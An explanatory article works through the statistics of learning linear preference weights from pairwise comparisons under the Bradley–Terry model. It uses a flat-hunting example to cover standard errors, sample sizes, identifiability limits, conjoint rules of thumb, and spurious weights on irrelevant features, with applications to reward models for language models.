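# Reliability of preference weights learned from small sets of human judgements

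## What does it mean to learn preference weights from comparisons?

Learning preference weights from comparisons is a statistical method for inferring what a person wants from their choices between pairs of options. Someone measures several properties of every option, shows the person two options at a time, and records which one the person prefers. A computer then fits a number, called a weight, to each property so that the weights together account for the answers as well as possible. Economists have long used such methods to study how households choose appliances and how anglers choose fishing sites. Engineers use them to teach robots how to move and to train the language models behind chatbots.

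Shen, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Missing Coefficients* that users may find it easier to choose between two outputs than to put numbers on what they value. With robots, the usual alternative to comparisons is demonstration. Bıyık (2022) notes in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* that people often demonstrate badly because a robot with many joints is hard to steer by hand, whereas anyone can watch two movements and pick the better one. However, each choice between two options provides at most one bit of information.

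### Features, weights and the reward

A feature is a measured property of an option, such as the rent of a flat or the length of a chatbot's answer. The reward is a score for the whole option (economists call it utility), and in the simplest and most common version it is a weighted sum of the features:

$$r(x) = w_1 x_1 + w_2 x_2 + \dots + w_d x_d$$

Here $x_j$ is the value of feature $j$, and the weight $w_j$ is the amount that one unit of that feature adds to the reward, or subtracts from it if the weight is negative. The linear form can still represent complicated rewards, since a feature may itself be a complicated function of the option. For language models, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, use the outputs of a trained network with its last layer removed as features, and treat the reward as a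 weighted sum of them. Holding the rest of the network fixed is a simplification that makes the mathematics tractable, but in practice developers often continue to train it too.

From here on, the example is a person looking for a flat. Each flat has 20 features, including floor area, rent, daylight, the age of the building and the storey. The person's true weights are 1.0 on floor area, −0.8 on rent and 0.5 on daylight. The other 17 features are irrelevant, meaning that their true weights are zero and they have no effect on what the person truly prefers. Yao, He and Gastpar (2025) argue in *Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* that most human preferences depend on only a handful of factors. Their example is a phone buyer who looks at price, camera and interface and hardly cares where the factory is. The person looking for a flat compares 100 pairs of flats. Whoever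 fits the weights sees the features and the person's answers, but does not know which three features matter.

The size of a weight depends on the unit of its feature. A weight on rent is a thousand times larger per thousand euros than per euro, though the preference is the same. The usual solution is to standardise the features. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of votes in a French chatbot arena where users compare two answers, divides the difference in each presentation feature by its standard deviation, so that every coefficient refers to a difference of one standard deviation. The flats example follows the same convention, so the difference between the two flats in a pair has variance 1 on every feature. The example also makes these differences independent of each other, although in reality larger flats usually cost more. This deliberately makes the method's task easier, so that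 any errors in the example come from having only 100 answers rather than from correlated features.

### From rewards to answers

People are not perfectly consistent, so the reward has to settle how probable an answer is and not the answer itself. Nearly all the work on this subject uses the Bradley–Terry model for the purpose. Fang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model*, trace it to Ernst Zermelo in 1929 and to Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, who formalised it in 1952. In its original form every competitor $i$ has a strength $\gamma_i > 0$ and beats competitor $j$ with probability $\gamma_i/(\gamma_i+\gamma_j)$. Writing the reward as the logarithm of the strength turns this into

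$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1 and passes through one half at zero. The difference $r(A)-r(B)$ is the margin. With a linear reward the margin depends only on the feature difference $d = x_A - x_B$, the features of one option minus those of the other, and equals $w^\top d$, the sum of each weight times its difference.

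Suppose flat A is one unit larger than flat B and one unit cheaper, with the same daylight. The differences in size, price and daylight are (1, −1, 0), and the margin is 1.0 × 1 + (−0.8) × (−1) + 0.5 × 0 = 1.8. The logistic function turns this into a probability of 0.86 that the person picks A. In another pair, A is one unit larger but half a unit more expensive, with one unit less daylight. The differences are (1, 0.5, −1), the margin is 1.0 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.1, and the probability is 0.52. The person slightly prefers A here, but a single answer is almost as likely to be B. Differences on the other 17 features don't change either probability.

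Across all pairs the margin has a variance of 1.0² + 0.8² + 0.5² = 1.89, so its standard deviation is 1.37. If the feature differences follow a normal distribution, the person picks the flat with the higher true reward about 72 times in 100. In about 28 of the 100 answers, then, the person picks the flat with the lower true reward, and nobody can tell from the record which answers these are. Even the true weights would therefore predict only about 72% of new answers correctly.

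The logistic curve is a modelling choice, and *Learning Linear Utility Functions From Pairwise Comparison Queries* (Ge, Juba and Vorobeychik, 2024) treats it as one member of a larger family of models, in which the person adds random noise to the reward of each option and picks the option with the higher total. Normally distributed noise gives the Thurstone–Mosteller model, an older alternative with a very similar curve. People's choices can depart from every model in this family, and the resulting errors need not shrink as more answers are collected.

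### Fitting the weights

In the original Bradley–Terry model, each competitor gets a separate score, which works when every competitor plays many matches. Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, give the example of a chatbot arena with 130 language models and more than 1.7 million comparisons, an average of over 26,000 per model. The 100 pairs of flats, by contrast, may contain 200 different flats, each seen once, which is too little data to estimate a useful separate score for each. Using features solves this problem because all flats share the same 20 weights, so each answer helps to score every flat, including those the person has never seen. Sun and colleagues credit the use of features to a 1973 paper by Springall and observe that it turns the task into ordinary logistic regression on the feature differences.

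Logistic regression is the standard method for predicting a yes-or-no outcome from a set of numbers. Here the outcome is "preferred the first flat" and the numbers are the 20 differences. The regression needs no constant term, because which flat comes first is arbitrary and swapping the two must turn a probability of 0.86 into 0.14. Write $s_i = +1$ if the person preferred the first flat of pair $i$ and $s_i = -1$ if they preferred the second. The log-likelihood of a set of weights is then

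$$\ell(w) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \log \sigma\big(s_i\, w^\top d_i\big)$$

that is, the logarithm of the probability that those weights assign to the whole record of answers. The maximum-likelihood estimate $\hat w$ is the set of weights that makes it as large as possible.

Under the true weights, the pair with a margin of 1.8 contributes log 0.86 = −0.15 if the person picks flat A and log 0.14 = −1.95 if they pick flat B. For the pair with a margin of 0.1 the two contributions are −0.64 and −0.74, so that either answer costs about the same. Candidate weights lose a great deal only when they are confident and wrong. The condition for the maximum makes the mechanics plainer. It comes from setting the slope of $\ell$ to zero:

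$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \Big(1 - \sigma\big(s_i\, \hat w^\top d_i\big)\Big)\, s_i\, d_i = 0$$

Each answer shifts the weights towards the features of the preferred flat, in proportion to how improbable the answer was under the current weights. In the pair with margin 1.8, the shift is multiplied by 0.86 if the person makes the surprising choice of flat B, and by 0.14 if they choose A. The estimate is the set of weights at which all these shifts cancel. The vector $d_i$ contains all 20 differences, and the formula does not distinguish the three that matter from the rest.

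There is no closed formula for $\hat w$, but it is easy to find because the log-likelihood is concave, so a search cannot get stuck on a false peak. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025) first learned the features from many users and then the weights of one new user. They found the first stage unstable, while the second was a plain logistic regression without those difficulties. A computer can find the best-fitting weights for 100 answers in an instant, but with so few comparisons, those weights may still be some way from the true ones.

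### What comparisons cannot reveal

Adding the same constant to every option's reward changes no probability, because the formula uses only the margin. Fang and colleagues describe the model as identifiable only up to an additive constant, which statisticians fix by convention, for instance by making all rewards sum to zero. We can therefore learn from the answers that flat A is better than flat B, but not whether A is good enough to rent. A feature also drops out if the two flats in every pair share it. If all 200 flats were in one city, we could not learn from the answers what the person would give up to live in another.

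Comparisons determine the size of the weights only relative to the noise in a person's choices. Hess and Train (2017), in *Correlation and Scale in Mixed Logit Models*, write the reward that a person acts on as the weighted sum of features plus a noise term, which stands for everything that affects the choice but is missing from the features. Doubling both parts leaves the person's choices unchanged, since utility has no units of its own. Bierlaire, in *Derivation of the logit model*, makes the same point with a scale parameter $\mu$ that multiplies the reward. The data determine the products $\mu w_j$ but not $\mu$ or $w_j$ separately, so analysts usually set $\mu$ to 1 and estimate the weights.

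The length of the fitted weights is therefore partly a measure of consistency. If a second person with the same tastes in flats answered while distracted, the fitted weights might come out at half the size, at 0.5, −0.4 and 0.25. The probability for the pair with margin 1.8 would then fall from 0.86 to 0.71. This person would still care as much about rent, since one unit of rent offsets 0.8 units of floor area in both cases. Changing the scale leaves such ratios unchanged. If a person's answers always agreed with some set of weights, the scale would have no upper limit, because doubling those weights would make the same answers even more probable.

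Researchers handle this in two ways. Zhu and colleagues set the noise level to 1. The flat example uses that convention, so 1.0, −0.8 and 0.5 are weights relative to noise of a standard size. Shen and colleagues instead force the weights to be positive and sum to one, and estimate a separate "temperature" for the noise. With rent replaced by cheapness to make its weight positive, the person looking for a flat would have weights of 0.43, 0.35 and 0.22 and a temperature of 0.43. The two conventions give identical probabilities, but anyone comparing the weights of two people, or of one person on two days, has to know which one was used.

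### Three ways to be close to the truth

Whether 100 answers are enough depends on what the weights are for. Ge and colleagues separate two aims. One is to predict which of two new options the person really prefers, and the other is to recover the weights themselves. They contrast both with another measure, which Zhu and colleagues use. Each has its own definition of error.

The ordering error is the share of new pairs that the learned weights put in the wrong order. Ge and colleagues measure it against the person's true preference rather than their noisy answers, so perfect weights score zero. The closest observable measure is held-out accuracy, the share of answers predicted correctly among comparisons not used in the fitting. For the flats, it cannot be expected to rise above about 72%.

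The Euclidean error is the distance between the two sets of weights, $\lVert \hat w - w \rVert$, which is the square root of the summed squared errors. It counts a mistake of 0.3 equally on any weight, even one the data had no bearing on.

The covariance-weighted error discounts mistakes that make no difference to the pairs at hand. It uses the covariance matrix of the feature differences,

$$\Sigma = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} d_i d_i^\top$$

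a table whose diagonal shows how much each feature difference varies in the data and whose other entries show how far two of them vary together. For the flats the diagonal entries are about 1. The others are zero in the long run, but in a sample of 100 pairs they scatter around zero by about 0.1. The error is $\sqrt{(\hat w - w)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat w - w)}$, and Yao and colleagues spell out what its square amounts to: the average squared mistake in the margin over the pairs in the data.

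Three faulty sets of weights for the flats show how much the measures can differ. In the first, every weight is twice its true size. In the second, the three relevant weights are right, but one irrelevant feature has a weight of 0.5 instead of 0. The third changes the example for this comparison only, so that the number of rooms, an irrelevant feature, always differs between two flats by exactly as much as floor area does. The learned weights give 0.5 to each instead of 1.0 to floor area. The figures use long-run covariances and assume normally distributed differences.

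| Learned weights | Ordering error | Euclidean error | Covariance-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weights doubled | 0% | 1.37 | 1.37 |
| Spurious weight of 0.5 on one feature | 11% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Floor area's weight split with a duplicate feature | 0% | 0.71 | 0 |

Doubled weights give no useful estimate of how sure the person is, but they still rank the flats correctly, which is enough for choosing one. Sun and colleagues emphasize that a reward can likewise pick the best of several chatbot answers if it preserves their true order, however distorted its scale. Splitting the weight between rooms and floor area is harmless as long as the two go together, but it misleads when a flat has many tiny rooms. More comparisons of the same kind would not expose the mistake. Shen and colleagues state the general rule that answers carry no direct information about weights in directions in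 which the feature differences never vary.

The aims also require different amounts of data. Ge and colleagues prove that if the person never errs, a manageable number of comparisons is enough to predict further answers, however the pairs are distributed. Even then, recovering the weights to within a small Euclidean distance can be infeasible if the learner cannot choose the pairs, because many different sets of weights may order all the likely pairs identically. Zhu and colleagues prove that under the Bradley–Terry model, the maximum-likelihood estimate converges in the covariance-weighted error. Where the feature differences vary in every direction, as with the flats, the guarantee also applies to the weights themselves.

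Noise in the answers helps in learning the weights but makes prediction harder when options are nearly equal. It helps because how often the person chooses A, say 86% or 52% of the time, reveals the size of the margin, whereas an infallible person would choose A every time in both cases. Ge and colleagues show that with noisy answers even prediction has no efficient general guarantee, using a proof in which the learner sees only pairs that are almost tied. For the flats with margin 0.1, the person would have to judge the same pair independently about 1,600 times before the share of answers for A exceeded one half by twice its standard error.

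### How small is a small set of judgements?

When all the answers come from one person, that person's patience limits the number of comparisons to the tens. To teach a robot this way, for example, a person has to watch two movements before giving each answer. Shenfeld and colleagues adapt a chatbot to its user by estimating the user's weights from 10 to 20 questions, whereas an ordinary reward model for the general public takes thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled pairs. In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features* (2025), Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues also freeze the features and fit only the weights for a new user, from a few examples. Shen and colleagues use 10 to 100 comparisons for each simulated user and 16 to 29 features, which are scores on standard measures of a text such as a radiology summary or a short story.

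With language models, a "small" set can mean hundreds or thousands of comparisons. In one experiment, Yao and colleagues kept a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, fixed and trained only its last layer to score answers. That layer has 2,048 features, and the training sets ranged from about 800 to 3,200 comparisons, or between 0.4 and 1.6 for each weight. The person looking for a flat supplies more data per weight, since the 100 pairs of flats amount to five comparisons for each. Shen and colleagues have between three and six per weight at their largest budget and less than one at their smallest.

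## How many comparisons are needed to recover the weights?

The person looking for a flat gives 100 answers, five for every weight. This leaves each weight uncertain by about 0.23, nearly half the true weight on daylight. Reducing that uncertainty to 0.1 takes about 550 answers. Both numbers come from a short calculation that starts with a single answer.

### The information in one answer

Suppose that only one weight, $w_j$, is unknown, and that the person prefers the first flat of a pair with probability $p$. The log-likelihood of their answer, as a function of $w_j$, has slope $(1-p)\,d_j$ if they choose the first flat and $-p\,d_j$ if they choose the second. At the true weight these slopes average zero, and their variance is

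$$p(1-p)\,d_j^2$$

Statisticians call this the Fisher information of the answer. It is also the curvature of the log-likelihood, so when it is large, only a narrow range of weights fits the answers well.

The factor $p(1-p)$ is the variance of a yes-or-no answer. It is at most a quarter, which it reaches only when both answers are equally likely. Li and Xu (2026) also use this limit in *Error Bounds for Statistical Estimators in BTL Model with Parametric Multivariate Utility*. The variance is 0.25 for the pair of flats with margin 0.1 but only 0.12 for the pair with margin 1.8, because we could have guessed the second pair's answer in advance.

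The information from independent answers adds up. The feature differences have variance 1, so $n$ answers carry at most $n/4$ units of information about each weight. An unbiased estimate cannot have a variance below one divided by the information (the Cramér–Rao bound), and therefore

$$\text{standard error} \;\ge\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{n/4}} = \frac{2}{\sqrt n}$$

With 100 comparisons, the lowest possible standard error is 0.2. The standard errors for the flats are slightly higher because in many pairs one flat is much more likely to be chosen. Averaged over all pairs, $p(1-p)$ is 0.184, which gives the weight of each irrelevant feature a standard error of $1/\sqrt{100 \times 0.184} = 0.23$. The standard errors for the three relevant weights are somewhat larger: 0.28 for floor area, 0.26 for rent and 0.24 for daylight. Pairs that differ a lot in floor area would be the most useful for learning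 its weight, but their answers also tend to be predictable.

Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of comparisons, so halving them takes four times as many comparisons. The next table extends this calculation to larger samples and adds the Euclidean and ordering errors from the first section.

| Comparisons | Standard error of an irrelevant weight | Euclidean error | Ordering error |
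|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.23 | 1.06 | 20% |
| 550 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 10% |
| 2,500 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 5% |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.11 | 2% |

After 100 comparisons, the Euclidean error is 1.06, while the true weight vector has a length of only 1.37. The learned weights still order four out of five new pairs correctly, because the errors in the 20 weights are independent and partly cancel when we add up a flat's reward. Reducing the Euclidean error to 0.1, rather than the error on each weight, would take about 11,000 comparisons.

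### What correlated features cost

Suppose, for the moment, that the feature differences were not all independent and that the number of rooms had a correlation of 0.9 with floor area. To learn the weight on rooms we can use only the part of the difference in rooms that floor area does not predict, and that part has a variance of just $1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19$. The variance of the estimated weight therefore grows by a factor of

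$$\frac{1}{1-0.81} \approx 5.3$$

and its standard error rises from 0.23 to 0.54. Getting it down to 0.1 would take about 2,900 comparisons instead of 550.

The errors in the two weights are closely linked. If rooms get too much weight by chance, floor area gets too little. The sum of the weights therefore has a standard error of only 0.28, compared with about 0.55 for each weight. We would know quite well how much the person values a flat that is larger and has more rooms, but not which of the two they care about. This uncertainty has little effect on predictions as long as larger flats also tend to have more rooms.

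### Why small samples do worse than the formula

All these figures are large-sample approximations, and they are optimistic for 100 answers and 20 weights, partly because independent features still correlate by chance in a small sample. In ordinary linear regression with 100 observations and 20 features, these chance correlations raise the variance of each estimate by 27% on average. The same correction would raise the 0.23 to 0.26, and logistic regression has further errors.

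Li and Xu split the error of the maximum-likelihood estimate into a random part (described by the standard error), a bias, and a remainder. The bias comes from the curvature of the logistic function and usually makes the weights too large. The bias and the remainder shrink faster than the random part as comparisons accumulate, so they matter mostly in small samples. Li and Xu note that surveys often collect few responses because of cost or fatigue, which makes relying on large-sample theory questionable.

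With even fewer answers, there may be no finite estimate. This happens when some set of weights agrees with every answer, because making those weights larger then always improves the fit. Statisticians call such data separated. With 20 features and 20 or fewer pairs in general position, the data are always separated. With 40 pairs, they would be separated half the time even if the person tossed a coin for every answer, and real preferences make separation more likely because they already follow a set of weights. For large problems with normally distributed features, Emmanuel Candès and Pragya Sur derived a formula for how many comparisons are needed before a finite estimate usually exists. By their formula, the flats need roughly 50.

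Software will still return weights for separated data if the analyst limits their size or adds a penalty. Li and Xu warn that the size of the estimate in the separated direction then depends mainly on the strength of that penalty. Someone who fits weights to 30 answers might therefore report a weight of 1.5 that looks reliable but is largely the result of a software setting.

### A guarantee for a given list of pairs

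The standard error describes one weight at a time. Zhu and colleagues instead bound the covariance-weighted error of all the weights together. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\sqrt{(\hat w - w)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat w - w)} \;\le\; C\,\sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{\gamma^2\, n}}$$

where $d$ is the number of features and $n$ the number of comparisons. The risk that the bound fails is $\delta$, and $C$ is a constant that the theorem leaves unspecified. The constant $\gamma$ is the smallest value that $p(1-p)$ can take, given limits on the size of the features and the weights. The bound holds for any fixed list of pairs. If the feature differences do not vary in every direction, a small extra term enters the formula.

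The proof compares the slope of the log-likelihood at the true weights with its curvature. The slope would be zero if the answers matched their probabilities exactly, but chance usually makes it nonzero. Measured on the right scale, each feature contributes about $1/n$ to the square of this slope, which is where $d/n$ comes from. The curvature is at least $\gamma$ times the covariance matrix. The estimate can move away from the true weights only until the curvature cancels the slope, so the error is at most about the slope divided by the curvature.

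Greater certainty raises the bound only slightly. For the flats, lowering $\delta$ from 5% to 0.1% changes $d + \log(1/\delta)$ from 23 to 27, which raises the bound by 8%. The number of features has a much larger effect, since doubling it about doubles the number of comparisons needed.

The bound is useful for these proportions but not for planning a survey. The most uneven of 100 pairs of flats typically has a margin of about 3.7, for which $p(1-p)$ is 0.023. If we use that value for $\gamma$ and set $C$ to 1, the bound is about 20, whereas the large-sample error is 1.06. Most of the gap arises because the bound is calculated as if every answer carried as little information as the least informative one.

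In general, a cleverer method could not manage with fewer comparisons. Yao and colleagues report that the best possible rate for the squared covariance-weighted error is $d/n$, the square of the rate that Zhu and colleagues obtain. This rate is minimax, meaning that for every method there are some true weights on which its average squared error is at least a constant times $d/n$. Only additional knowledge can improve on it, such as knowing that few of the weights are nonzero. For the flats, $d/n$ is 0.2 and the squared error is about 1.1, so the constant is between five and six, close to one divided by the average $p(1-p)$ of 0.184. Li and Xu show that Fisher information also governs the lower limits on error in finite samples, so the simple standard-error calculation identifies the right source of difficulty even where it underestimates the error.

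### From the weighted error to the weights

The covariance-weighted error can be small while the weights are wrong, as happened in the first section when floor area shared its weight with a duplicate feature. To get from there to the Euclidean error, we need the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance matrix, $\lambda_{\min}$. This is the variance of the feature differences in the direction in which they vary least. Since $v^\top \Sigma v$ is at least $\lambda_{\min} \lVert v \rVert^2$ for every vector $v$, it follows that

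$$\lVert \hat w - w \rVert \;\le\; \frac{1}{\sqrt{\lambda_{\min}}}\,\sqrt{(\hat w - w)^\top \Sigma\,(\hat w - w)}$$

Ge and colleagues use this step to turn Zhu and colleagues' guarantee into one for the weights themselves, and extend it to noise curves other than the logistic. For independent features, the smallest eigenvalue $\lambda_{\min}$ is 1 in the long run, and the two errors are equal. If rooms and floor area have a correlation of 0.9, $\lambda_{\min}$ is 0.1, and the Euclidean error can be 3.2 times the weighted one. Even with independent features, $\lambda_{\min}$ is typically only about 0.3 in a sample of 100 pairs.

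The gap between the two errors can be large in the original Bradley–Terry setting, where each option has its own score. Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2015) find in *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* that, with $d$ separate scores, the best rate is again $d/n$ for the squared weighted error but $d^2/n$ for the squared Euclidean error. Each comparison involves only two of the $d$ options, so the average variance per score is of order $1/d$, and dividing $d/n$ by that gives $d^2/n$. For 200 flats with 100 comparisons, $d^2/n$ would be 400, compared with a $d/n$ of 0.2 for the 20 shared weights.

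The 100 pairs contain 200 different flats, but in practice people often compare the same few options repeatedly. With only 15 flats, the differences between them would span at most 14 directions, so no number of comparisons could determine 20 weights. *On the Sample Complexity of Rank Regression from Pairwise Comparisons* (Kadıoğlu, Tian and colleagues, 2021) studies random pairs drawn from a fixed pool of options. It proves that, for an error of $\epsilon$ up to an overall scale, a pool of about $d/(\epsilon^2\lambda_{\min})$ options is enough, with that number multiplied by the pool size as the number of comparisons, ignoring logarithms. Here $\lambda_{\min}$ refers to the options' features, not their differences.

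Multiplying by the size of the pool is probably too pessimistic. Kadıoğlu and colleagues analyse a simple averaging formula instead of the maximum-likelihood estimate. The bound of Zhu and colleagues also covers lists that reuse options, as long as the answers are independent given the pairs. Reuse then affects the bound only through the covariance matrix. The result from Kadıoğlu and colleagues is still a good reason to vary the options as well as ask more questions.

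### When the pairs reveal nothing

All the positive results so far require noise of a known form. Ge and colleagues prove that without noise, some ways of generating pairs make the weights impossible to recover, however many comparisons the learner collects. They assume that the person never makes a mistake, that the weights are non-negative and sum to one, and that the learner cannot choose the pairs.

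The proof uses pairs in which one option is better on every feature. For example, flats might be described by floor area, cheapness and daylight, with the first flat in each pair larger, cheaper and brighter. A person who cares only about floor area prefers the first flat every time, and so does a person who cares only about cheapness. Their weights are (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0), which are $\sqrt 2$ apart. Their answers are identical, so the learner must produce the same estimate for both people, and no estimate can be closer than $\sqrt2/2$ to both. However many pairs of this kind they compare, the squared error for at least one of them is therefore at least one half, with a probability of at least one half.

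In this example, answers from a person who makes no errors cannot distinguish between the weights under consideration, even though the feature differences can vary in every direction and their covariance matrix may therefore be well conditioned. Such a person's answer depends only on the sign of the margin, which is positive for all of these weights.

This changes when the answers are noisy. Suppose the first flat is two units larger and half a unit cheaper. Under the Bradley–Terry model, the person with a weight of 1 on floor area and 0 elsewhere picks it with probability 0.88, while the person with a weight of 1 on cheapness picks it with probability 0.62. A few dozen independent judgements of such pairs would usually distinguish the two. We can work out the margin from the share of answers for each option, so pairs with different feature differences give us equations for the weights.

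This relies heavily on the logistic curve being right. The model also predicts that 14% of the time the person will reject a flat that is one unit larger, one unit cheaper and otherwise just as good. Many people would almost never do that once they noticed both differences. If so, the fitted weights would reflect how carefully people read the descriptions more than what they value. Pairs that involve a real trade-off, such as a larger flat with a higher rent, depend less on this assumption because even just knowing which flat the person prefers is informative.

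Predicting preferences is easier than recovering weights. For an infallible person, the number of comparisons that suffices for an ordering error of $\varepsilon$ grows in proportion to $d/\varepsilon$, so halving the error takes only twice as many answers. Ge and colleagues also show that their negative result for predicting from noisy answers no longer holds if the pairs are spread out enough not to cluster near ties. Normally distributed differences, as with the flats, meet this condition. The impossibility results are therefore a reason to avoid badly distributed pairs, not to dismiss ordinary comparisons as useless. Ge and colleagues obtain much stronger guarantees when the learner can choose the pairs.

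### The minimum number of questions

Drago, Mussi and Metelli (2026), in *Online Compatible Reward Identification from Preference Feedback*, study the minimum number of comparisons that any method needs to find a compatible reward, meaning one that reproduces a person's preferences between all possible sequences of behaviour, including those the agent would never carry out. The agent, such as a robot, goes through $H$ steps, and at each step it is in one of $S$ situations and takes one of $A$ actions. Every combination has its own reward, with no shared features. The person compares whole sequences.

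If the person never makes mistakes and the researcher fixes all the questions in advance, the worst case requires $H\,SA(SA-1)/2$ questions, one for every pair of combinations at every step. If each question can depend on earlier answers, the minimum is on the order of $H\,SA\log_2(SA)$, because the task is then equivalent to sorting a list. For a single step with ten combinations, that is 45 questions in the first case and about 33 in the second.

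Drago and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, leaving out even one necessary question produces the largest possible error. Without that question, either of two sequences could be the better one, and in some problems all of the reward depends on which it is. In most problems, a missing comparison between two mediocre actions would cause little error, and shared features would often let us infer the answer from other comparisons.

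Under the Bradley–Terry model, the minimum would drop to $H(SA-1)$ questions if the person could report the exact probability of each preference. Each probability gives one difference in reward, so nine of them fix the ten rewards up to a constant. Real people give only yes-or-no answers, so the researcher has to repeat every question to estimate its probability. In Drago and colleagues' upper bound, the number of repetitions grows with $1/\epsilon^2$, where $\epsilon$ is the error allowed in the reward, and with $1/V^2$, where $V$ is the smallest value of $p(1-p)$ among the chosen questions and $p$ is the probability that the person prefers the first option. It therefore helps to compare options that the person finds almost equally good.

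They consider this counterintuitive, and possibly a limitation of the Bradley–Terry model, since one might expect clear preferences to be more informative. But it agrees with the calculation for a single answer. After 1,600 independent judgements of each pair, the standard error of the estimated margin is 0.05 for the pair with margin 0.1 and 0.07 for the pair with margin 1.8. Near-ties are therefore useful for measuring rewards, although it takes more judgements to find out which option people prefer.

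### Rules of thumb in market research

Market researchers have faced the same question for decades in conjoint analysis, which infers the value of product features from people's ratings of, or choices between, products. Orme (2019), in *Sample Size Issues for Conjoint Analysis*, gives a popular rule for surveys based on choices:

$$\frac{N\,t\,a}{c} \ge 500$$

Here $N$ is the number of respondents, $t$ the number of questions each one answers, $a$ the number of products per question and $c$ the largest number of levels, such as possible prices, that any feature has. The left side is roughly how often each level appears in the whole survey. With 100 respondents, ten questions, three products per question and three levels, it comes to 1,000. Richard Johnson, who wrote a widely used program for such surveys, proposed the rule. Orme worries that people use it to justify samples that are too small,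 since Johnson meant 500 as a minimum for those who cannot afford more. Orme recommends 1,000 or more where possible.

For questions with two products and features with two levels, the rule amounts to 500 comparisons. The standard error of each standardised weight is then at least $2/\sqrt{500} = 0.09$, so the rule gives about the same precision as the 550 comparisons for the flats. With 1,000 comparisons, the standard error is at least 0.06. A hundred answers from one person is only a fifth of the rule's minimum. The rule also ignores the number of features and the correlations between them, which does little harm in a large, balanced survey but is a serious omission when there are five answers per weight.

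Another rule in the same chapter, for surveys in which people rate products, is to collect three times as many observations as there are values to estimate. That would be about 60 for the flats, but a choice between two flats usually gives less information than a rating, so 60 choices may not be enough. Orme also recommends at least 300 respondents for robust results and says that 30 to 60 may do for exploratory work. These numbers are mainly meant to make the respondents representative of the market, so they don't apply when we want to know what one particular person likes.

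The rules rest on the statistics of proportions, on experience and on studies of past surveys. In about 20 commercial data sets, Johnson and Orme found that asking each respondent ten questions reduced error about as much as asking ten times as many respondents one question each. Orme adds that it would be ridiculous to extend this to one respondent answering 1,000 questions. People get tired, and their answers eventually become unreliable. The formula $2/\sqrt n$ counts every answer equally, so for a single person it underestimates the error more as the list gets longer.

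Bliemer and Rose (2005), in *Efficiency and Sample Size Requirements for Stated Choice Studies*, criticise such rules and replace them with a calculation. The standard theory of sample sizes, they argue, tells researchers how to estimate what share of people choose an option, not how to estimate weights. They start from a guess at the true weights, for instance from a pilot study, and use Fisher information to work out the standard error $\mathrm{se}_1$ that a single respondent would give. With $N$ respondents it is $\mathrm{se}_1/\sqrt N$. For a weight to differ from zero at the usual 95% level, it has to be at least 1.96 times its standard error, and so

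$$N \ge \left(\frac{1.96\;\mathrm{se}_1}{w_j}\right)^2$$

A single sample size for a whole survey can mislead because some values take more respondents to estimate than others. In one example with seven values to estimate, seven respondents answering 12 questions each are enough for six of them, but the seventh, a constant that expresses a general liking for one of the two alternatives, would need about 60 respondents.

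If we treat each comparison of flats as one unit, the formula gives about 30 comparisons for floor area, 41 for rent and 92 for daylight. The first two are too low to trust, because with 20 features the data would often be separated at that size. For daylight, 92 comparisons give only about a 50% chance of success, since the estimate falls below its expected value half the time. An 80% chance would take about 190 comparisons. For the 17 irrelevant features, the formula divides by zero and gives no sample size.

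## Why does a small sample give weight to irrelevant features?

The person looking for a flat does not care which storey it is on, but the learned weight on storey will almost never be zero. Among 100 pairs, the preferred flats will by chance be slightly higher or lower on average than the rejected ones, and maximum likelihood estimation fits the weight to that difference as if it reflected a preference.

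### How a coincidence becomes a weight

For each pair, we can subtract the rejected flat's storey from the preferred flat's. Storey has no effect on the choice, so the difference is as likely to be positive as negative, and its standard deviation is 1. The average over 100 pairs has a standard deviation of 0.1. If the higher flat won 56 of the 100 pairs, we would expect an average of about 0.1. Chance could easily produce that split, just as it could produce 56 heads in 100 coin tosses.

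Moya, Semendinger and colleagues (2026), in *Spurious Correlation Learning in Preference Optimization*, derive how such an average turns into a weight. They study Direct Preference Optimization, a way of training language models directly on comparisons, and show that with linear features it amounts to logistic regression on feature differences. When the margins are small, and apart from a scale factor, the fitted weights are

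$$\hat w \approx 2\,\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $\mu$ is the average feature difference between preferred and rejected options. For uncorrelated features with variance 1, each weight is twice its average difference, so a chance difference of 0.1 gives storey a weight of 0.2. The margins between flats are not that small, which raises the typical size to 0.23, the standard error from the previous section.

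Nothing in the fit penalises weight on irrelevant features. A weight of zero on storey would fit best only if the storey differences, each multiplied by how improbable the answer was under the fitted model, happened to sum to exactly zero. Floor area, rent and daylight cannot explain the roughly 28 answers in which the person picks the flat with the lower true reward. Some of the 17 other features will happen to favour the chosen flat in most of those pairs.

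In large samples, each irrelevant feature raises the maximum log-likelihood by one half on average. All 17 together raise it by 8.5, which makes the 100 answers about 5,000 times as probable as under the best weights on the three relevant features alone. This better fit does not improve predictions for new flats. The weights on the irrelevant features account for about four fifths of the squared Euclidean error, and about 30% of the variation in learned reward between flats comes from these features.

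### The largest of 17 spurious weights

One spurious weight of 0.23 might be tolerable next to a true weight of 0.5 on daylight. But there are 17 of them, and anyone reading the list will notice the largest. In large samples each follows a normal distribution around zero with a standard error of 0.233, independently of the others. The chance that all 17 are smaller in size than some value $m$ is

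$$\left(2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m}{0.233}\right) - 1\right)^{17}$$

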